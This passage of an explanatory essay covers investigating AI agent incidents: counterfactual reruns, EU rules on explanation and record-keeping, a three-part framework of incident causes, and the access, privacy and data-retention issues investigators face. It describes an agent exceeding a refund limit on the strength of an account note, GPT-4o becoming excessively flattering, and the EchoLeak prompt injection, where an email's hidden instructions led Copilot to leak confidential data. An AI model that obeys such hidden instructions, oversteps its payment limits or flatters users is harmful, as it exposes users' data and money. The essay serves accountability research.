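We can work out a partial answer. Without the note, 1,000 runs would produce 700 escalations and 300 payments. Adding the note raises the number of payments to 400, so at least 100 of the 700 escalations (14%) would have become payments. With Gumbel noise, the share is exactly this minimum. With another sampler it could be higher, but no more than 57%, because the runs with the note produce only 400 payments. If the shop's software uses Gumbel noise, the shop could accurately tell her that the note would probably not have helped.

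A rate like this probably wouldn't satisfy the Court's test by itself, because it doesn't show which of her data the agent used or how. Adding a plain description of the data and of the part chance played would make a reasonable case that the test is met. A rate averaged over all customers would make a much weaker case. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, reads the judgment as requiring information about the individual case, including the possible effects of different data.

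A rate could help identify the main elements of a decision for Article 86, but the deployer would still have to explain the system's role. Article 12 requires records that a system makes while it operates, so a rate that an investigator produces afterwards doesn't meet this requirement. The investigator also needs good records to do the reruns, which can't replace any records that are missing.

An honest explanation could also give the customer a new complaint. She would learn that someone with the same account and request might have received the money because of a different random draw. Many people would consider that unfair even if the note had no influence. The shop could answer that complaint only by changing how it makes the decision.

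### Three kinds of cause

An outside investigator may have to explain an incident without knowing in advance which part of the system to examine. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes. They divide the possible causes of an agent incident into three kinds:

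| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible cause of the $340 payment |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions and the program around the model | The shop put the limit in the prompt and not in the payment tool |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information in this case | The account note said "priority customer" without saying what that allowed |
| Cognitive errors | Visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent treated the note as permission for an exception |

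Cognitive errors are flaws that someone can observe in the agent's output or behaviour, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. They are closest to the incident, but system and contextual factors give rise to them. Each entry in the right-hand column is a hypothesis, and all three could be true at once. The categories are useful mainly because they point to different repairs by different people. A programmer could add a gate, whoever manages the accounts could write clearer notes, and the model's developer could change its training.

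Two incidents from 2025 show that explanations within one category can require very different evidence. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so a record of that prompt largely explained the behavior. In April, an OpenAI update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. Conversation logs could not have revealed this cause, and OpenAI itself was unsure of it.

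The framework is less useful when public information is insufficient. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a genuine request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out which, Ezell and colleagues want Copilot's activity logs, its reasoning and the documentation of its defences. Those would help, but they acknowledge that reasoning can be unfaithful. Rerunning the assistant with a clear warning that the email came from an outsider would be a stronger test. If it still complied, a failure to recognise the source would be a less likely explanation.

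### What an outside investigator needs

To test an explanation in this way, an investigator needs four kinds of access:

| Access | What it allows in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Complete records | Checking that the note came from the database and what else the agent had read |
| The exact model version and settings | Testing the agent that paid, and not its successor |
| The environment | Giving the agent the same account, order and tools as before |
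| Permission to rerun | Deleting the note and counting the payments |

METR had most of the first but not the last for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Permission matters as much as technical access, because a company could share every transcript and still refuse to let anyone run the model with a changed prompt.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the model version, the non-sensitive settings and basic facts about the tools. They recommend that developers and deployers keep the more sensitive material and share it on request. That material includes full inputs and outputs for every component, a log of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the refund, the tool's state would include the account balance and any staff approvals.

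Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain any of this, because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. Developers have the information but little incentive to share it. Governments, however, can require disclosure. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause, although Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not yet described how to do such an analysis.

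Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to provide access to their systems, explain them and retain data. It can also inspect companies' premises and appoint independent experts. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. They usually wouldn't cover a shop's agent built on another company's model. The Act doesn't specify whether "access" includes restoring an incident and rerunning it with one thing changed, so an investigator might have to argue for that.

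### Objections to giving access

Privacy is the most immediate objection, because the refund transcript contains a customer's name, complaint and purchases. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting incident reports and giving fuller logs only to investigators. This works well when people only need to read the transcript, but redaction can spoil a rerun, because changing even a name could affect the outcome, as it did in some of the job decisions that Macar and colleagues studied. An investigator with only a redacted transcript would have to ask the company to run both the original name and a substitute to compare them.

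Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court ruled that a company can't decide by itself whether a trade secret justifies withholding information. It has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't bar access to all trade secrets in advance either. Under the amended AI Act, a company under investigation has to negotiate over business secrets when it wants to see the AI Office's file. These arrangements protect secrets reasonably well, but the public has to trust the conclusion without being able to examine the evidence.

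Outside access can also create security risks. Someone who can copy a model's weights could steal the model, and a published attack transcript could teach others to repeat the attack. Investigators can reduce the first risk by working on the company's premises or through a restricted interface that lets them run the model without copying it. Neither arrangement helps if the company has shut the model down, so investigators of a serious incident need a secured copy that they can still run.

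The objection about cost is stronger for some methods than for others. An investigation on METR's scale is expensive, and so is resampling every sentence of a long run. Testing the priority note would take only about 700 short runs, a modest amount of work for a complaint that could concern thousands of customers. Ezell and colleagues propose reserving the deepest access for the most severe incidents, which is sensible as long as someone other than the company decides which incidents are severe.

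The hardest problem may be that companies delete the records before anyone asks for them. Storage costs money, privacy policies favour short retention, and a company unsure of its liability may be reluctant to keep evidence against itself. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer normally stored nothing. They recommend longer retention for agents that can make purchases or help with financial decisions. The AI Office can order a company to preserve its data, but if a customer complains six weeks after a payment, a provider with a 30-day limit may already have deleted its copy.
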